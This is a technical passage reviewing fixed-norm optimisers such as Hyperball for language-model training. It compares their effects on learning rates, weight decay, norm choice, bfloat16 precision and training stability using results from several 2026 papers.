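nGPT, which Loshchilov and three co-authors introduced in 2024, is a transformer that keeps the rows or columns of its weight matrices at a fixed norm and uses no weight decay. It also changes the architecture, for example in how each layer's output joins the features. Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction*, compared the two parts. nGPT beat their ordinary architecture, but nGPT's architecture with their own fixed-norm optimiser beat nGPT, so the optimiser matters as well as the architecture.

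Hyperball leaves the architecture alone. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, built it as a wrapper around an existing optimiser, such as Adam or Muon. It records the initial norm $R$ of each weight matrix and then repeats four operations:

1. The base optimiser computes its update $u$.
2. Hyperball rescales $u$ to the length $\eta R$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
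3. It subtracts the rescaled update from the weights.
4. It rescales the weights to the norm $R$.

In one line, with $\|\cdot\|$ for the norm,

$$W \leftarrow R\,\frac{W - \eta R\, u/\|u\|}{\big\|W - \eta R\, u/\|u\|\big\|}$$

For a weight vector (10, 0), $R = 10$. If the learning rate is 0.1 and Adam's update is (0, −3), Hyperball shortens the update to (0, −1). Subtracting it gives (10, 1), whose norm is 10.05, and rescaling to norm 10 gives (9.95, 0.995). The vector has turned by about 5.7 degrees and its norm is unchanged. An update of (0, −0.003) would have had the same effect, because Hyperball uses only the update's direction.

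Without the rescaling, 300 sideways steps of length 1 would increase the vector's norm to 20, and the next step would turn it by only 2.9 degrees. Under Hyperball, a sideways step always turns the weights by about $\eta$ radians, so the learning rate sets the effective step size.

Weight decay has almost no effect when weight norms are fixed. For example, a step of (0, 1) from the weights (10, 0) turns them by 5.7 degrees, and shrinking the weights by 1% before the step increases the angle only to 5.8 degrees. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that the effect of decay vanishes to first order in the step size. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, added decay to their own fixed-norm optimiser and saw the loss change by at most 0.001.

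### Why the constraint need not limit the network

Fixing the norm of a matrix removes one number that training could otherwise adjust. In a typical transformer, another parameter can replace it. Many matrices come directly after RMSNorm, a layer that rescales the features so that their entries have a typical size of 1 and then multiplies each entry by a trainable gain $\gamma$:

$$f(h) = W\,(\gamma \odot \text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

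The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Multiplying $W$ by $c$ and dividing $\gamma$ by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. A network that needs the weights (30, 40) with a gain of 1 can therefore keep its weights at (6, 8), which have norm 10, and learn a gain of 5.

An and colleagues found that networks learned smaller gains when the fixed norm was larger. In a model with 600 million weights, raising the fixed norm fivefold changed the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) only from 15.30 to 15.33.

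The argument applies only where a trainable gain is available. Wen and colleagues use Hyperball for the matrices in the attention and fully connected blocks, and train the gains with ordinary Adam so that they remain free to change. They also don't fix the norms of the embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, because the length of an embedding may carry information about its token. This may be unnecessary, since Hägele and colleagues held every embedding at norm 1 in a model with 181 million weights, and it did at least as well as with free embeddings.

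Cosine logits at a fixed temperature also remove the effect of the norms, but they have a loss floor because no gain compensates for it. A trainable gain would act like a learned temperature and let the logits grow again. Hyperball with a free gain likewise does not reduce the network's ability to fit the data, but it does not limit the logits.

### Training tokens and learning rates

Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the amount of text usually considered efficient. They calculated that AdamW would have needed 20 to 30% more tokens to reach the same loss as Muon with Hyperball, a saving of 17 to 23% for Hyperball. AdamW would have needed about 10% more tokens to match Muon with weight decay, so the advantage of Hyperball over weight decay is about 9 to 18%. Hyperball started slightly worse and overtook weight decay as the learning rate fell.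 With 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to choose. When the team increased the depth of a narrow model from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, 3 with AdamW and 4 with Muon plus weight decay. Across widths from 128 to 2,048, the best learning rate with Hyperball again varied by a factor of about 1.4. The team tried learning rates a factor of $\sqrt 2$ apart, so 1.4 was the smallest difference they could detect.

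*Rethinking Language Model Scaling* found that the best learning rate for Hyperball changes with depth, and introduced HyperP, which adds rules for scaling the learning rate. Hyperball gives every layer an update of the same relative size, so the changes add up over $L$ layers. If the network scales each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt L$, the learning rate also has to fall like $1/\sqrt L$. In experiments where width grew with depth, the best learning rate halved from 0.016 at 8 layers to 0.008 at 24. With the depth rule, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The best learning rate also fell by roughly half for every tenfold increase in training text.

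With these rules, a model with 3.8 billion weights reached a loss that Muon with weight decay would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to reach. At that size, plain Hyperball, with a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model, was 0.70 times as efficient as Muon. The two groups used different normalisation layers and model shapes, which may explain part of their disagreement about depth. A fixed norm makes the step size predictable within a matrix, but the steps of many matrices still combine.

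Wen and colleagues also trained a model with 130 million weights on up to 128 billion tokens, or almost a thousand tokens per weight. Muon with Hyperball reached a lower loss than Muon with weight decay at every amount of text. Curves fitted to the results level off at 3.065 for Hyperball and 3.079 for weight decay. These runs are long enough for the late divergences that Chen and colleagues provoked, but the team reports the best loss from each sweep of learning rates, so the results don't show whether other runs in a sweep diverged.

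### A fixed norm as a learning-rate schedule

If only the direction of a matrix matters, fixing its norm should not make a better network possible. Wen and colleagues tested a related prediction with ordinary AdamW. At equilibrium, the angle by which each step turns the weights should depend on the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay setting $\lambda$ almost only through their product:

$$\text{angle} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\eta\lambda(1-\beta_1)}{1+(1-\eta\lambda)\beta_1}}$$

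They trained one model with $\eta = 0.002$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ and another with $\eta = 0.004$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the formula gives 0.0065 radians per step for both. The training losses were nearly the same, although the measured query and key matrices had norms about twice as large in the second run.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, went further and converted one kind of training into the other. While Hyperball runs, their method keeps track of the norm $s$ that the weights would have had under the ordinary optimiser. It then sets Hyperball's learning rate to

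$$\eta^H = \frac{\eta\,\|u\|}{(1-\eta\lambda)\,s}$$

where $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $u$ are the ordinary optimiser's learning rate, decay setting and update. It also rescales the gradients, since longer scale-invariant weights have smaller ones. On a strictly scale-invariant language model, the two optimisers then follow the same path in theory. In practice, Muon with Hyperball reproduced the loss curve of ordinary Muon, including its faster start. The reverse conversion gave ordinary Muon the lower final loss of Hyperball. A modified version also worked on a network that was not strictly scale-invariant.

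So for these weights, the benefit of a fixed norm comes from the effective step sizes it produces. In one comparison, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak for both optimisers, but Muon's weights had grown, so its effective step size fell to 4.7% of its peak. Hyperball stayed ahead even after Yuan and colleagues matched the final ratios, which suggests that the whole schedule matters, not just its end.

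By the same reasoning, an ordinary optimiser with the right schedule should be as stable as Hyperball on scale-invariant weights. The practical advantage of a fixed norm is that it prevents accidental changes to the schedule. For instance, weight decay can no longer push the weights below the critical norm. Training can still become unstable if the learning rate is too high or the loss's intrinsic curvature rises.

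### Which norm to fix

Hyperball fixes the Frobenius norm, which is the norm of a whole matrix. Other methods fix the norm of each row, or the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (10, 0) and (7.07, 7.07) both have a Frobenius norm of about 10, but the first can lengthen a vector tenfold and the second only about sevenfold. A spectral constraint would distinguish between these matrices, but Hyperball would not.

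An and colleagues compared the two constraints in their own optimiser, MACRO. The table shows perplexity on unseen text, averaged over five runs, where lower is better.

| Method | 240 million weights | 600 million | 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 20.72 | 15.37 | 12.99 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 20.55 | 15.23 | 12.92 |
| MACRO, fixed Frobenius norm | 20.58 | 15.29 | 12.85 |
| MACRO, fixed spectral norm | 20.50 | 15.30 | 12.90 |

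Every constrained method beat Muon, but by about 1% at most, and neither constraint was best at all three sizes. The Frobenius norm takes less compute to calculate, which favours it when the results are this close.

Hägele and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether they fixed the norm of each row, each column or the whole matrix. What did help was learning the magnitudes separately. Their method writes a matrix as

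$$W = \text{diag}(\gamma_{\text{row}})\;\hat W\;\text{diag}(\gamma_{\text{col}})$$

where $\hat W$ has a fixed norm, and trainable gains $\gamma$ scale its rows and columns. The gains do not let the network represent anything new, since an unconstrained matrix could do the same, but they separate learning a scale from learning a direction. A gain for every row and every column gave a lower loss than a single gain for the matrix. In models that activate only part of their weights for each token, the method with Muon reached AdamW's loss with roughly half the computation.

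A stricter option is to make the rows of a matrix orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried fourteen variants in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*. Their main comparison gives every row a fixed norm and a learned gain, then adds orthogonality only within blocks of rows. The table shows the final loss on unseen text.

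| Method | 360 million weights | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon with weight decay | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Muon with Hyperball | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Fixed row norms with row gains | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| The same, with orthogonal blocks of 32 rows | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

Orthogonality made the results slightly worse, and larger blocks made them worse still. One variant, which allowed learned mixing between rows and applied only to the query and key matrices, lowered the loss by 0.0046 in the smallest model but by only 0.0007 in the largest. At 360 million weights, a loss difference of about 0.005 was equivalent to training for roughly 5% more steps. Hyperball improved on carefully tuned Muon by about this much.

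Hu and colleagues also traced some earlier reports of larger gains to weak baselines. The published code for POET, a method that learns rotations of a fixed random matrix, stored the AdamW baseline in bfloat16. In float32, AdamW's loss was about 0.15 lower, and POET's lead in a short run shrank from 0.031 to 0.009. In longer runs of a separate implementation, POET did worse than AdamW.

### Measured divergences

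Most of this evidence concerns speed and tuning, and few experiments include counts of spikes or failed runs. An and colleagues report one clear divergence, in a model with 330 million weights. They had removed the usual RMSNorm layers with trainable gains but kept some normalisation without gains. The table gives the loss on unseen text at the three highest learning rates.

| Method | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
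|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.823 | 2.813 | diverged |
| Fixed Frobenius norm | 2.787 | 2.758 | 2.781 |
| Fixed spectral norm | 2.747 | 2.739 | 2.819 |

This result shows that fixed norms can widen the range of usable learning rates when normalisation is weaker. But the evidence is a single failure in an unusual architecture, at three times Muon's best learning rate. Once Muon's weights have changed length, the same learning rate also gives the optimisers different effective step sizes, so the test does not separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the step size.

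Their second experiment links norm growth to worse training more directly. When they stored the weights, gradients and optimiser averages in bfloat16 instead of float32, the final loss with Muon rose by 1.15 in a model with 240 million weights and by 0.94 in one with 600 million. With a fixed Frobenius norm, the loss rose by only 0.017 and 0.024.

Bfloat16 has so few digits that a change to a weight disappears if it is smaller than about 1/510 to 1/256 of the weight. Weight decay usually removes far less than that per step, so rounding cancels it completely. Without decay, Muon's weights grow. In one key matrix, the norm reached about 129 after roughly 2,500 steps, while each update had a length of about 0.32, or 0.25% of the weights. Many of the updates then disappeared as well. Under a fixed norm the relative size of an update equals the learning rate, so updates survive until the learning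 rate becomes very small. An and colleagues estimate the surviving share as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\tau/\eta)^2}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{510}$$

which is 98% at a learning rate of 0.01, 71% at 0.002 and 25% at 0.0005. The harm here is lost learning, not a loss spike, and storing the weights in float32 avoids most of it.

Fixed norms did not prevent every instability. When Hu and colleagues trained an image-generating transformer without QK-norm, runs occasionally diverged late in training, both with AdamW and with fixed row norms plus learned gains. Runs with orthogonal blocks and a single gain per block never diverged, because this constraint limits the product of queries and keys. Adding QK-norm stopped the other runs from diverging and gave better images. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute the stability to control of the attention logits. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' finding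 that oversized attention logits directly damage training.

In the HyperP experiments, too, fixing the norms of the weight matrices was not enough to keep the router's logits from growing. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* reports results for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks. The models used SqrtGate, which multiplies each block's output by the square root of its routing weight. The size of their features, the share of extreme values and the size of the logits inside the model did not get worse as the models grew from 0.9 to 13.3 billion weights. When SqrtGate was removed, a measure of the router's logits (the average of $\log^2 Z$) rose from about 25 to more than 190, with frequent spikes.

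In 20-layer models without routers, the outputs of the fully connected blocks also jumped in size after about 110 billion tokens, both with and without QK-norm. A model that combined QK-norm with gates on the attention outputs had no such jump. The theoretical bound on the logits assumes that the input to each matrix keeps a typical size of about 1, and trainable gains can violate that assumption.

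A much larger run gives indirect evidence that fixed norms can be stable at scale. Marin's *About Delphi*, the model card of an open language model, describes training 25 billion weights on 628 billion tokens with Adam and Hyperball and without weight decay. A forecast from smaller models predicted the final loss to within 0.2%. A serious divergence would probably have made the forecast inaccurate, but brief spikes would not, and the card does not report their number.

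These experiments also do not cover slingshots, which occur only when a network is nearly certain of all its training examples. Hyperball might work badly in that state. If all gradients in a matrix shrink far below Adam's $\epsilon$, Adam's updates shrink too, but Hyperball rescales them to full length. Raising $\epsilon$ stopped slingshots in 2022 partly by keeping such updates small, and Hyperball would largely remove that protection. But a gradient that grows again could not suddenly lengthen the step, because every step already has the same length. Training the division network with Hyperball, with both the standard and the corrected loss, would show which effect is larger.

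### Fixed norms and the z-loss

Marin also ran *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* to decide whether to use the z-loss by default. The z-loss is a penalty that keeps the output logits from all drifting in the same direction. Chen and colleagues cite Marin tests in which removing it made results substantially worse. A fixed norm on the output layer would not make the penalty redundant.

If every token vector has norm 1 and the features have $d$ entries and norm $\sqrt d$, the average token vector has a norm of at most 1 and can shift all logits by at most $\sqrt d$. This limit is about 23 for 512 entries and 73 for the 5,376 entries of Delphi's features. Both values are well below the average logits of 183 and 498 that Liu and colleagues saw without any control, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 73 are 0.5 apart, which is coarse enough to blur the differences between likely tokens. A trainable gain on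 the features can raise the limit. The z-loss penalises the shift itself, whichever parameters produce it.
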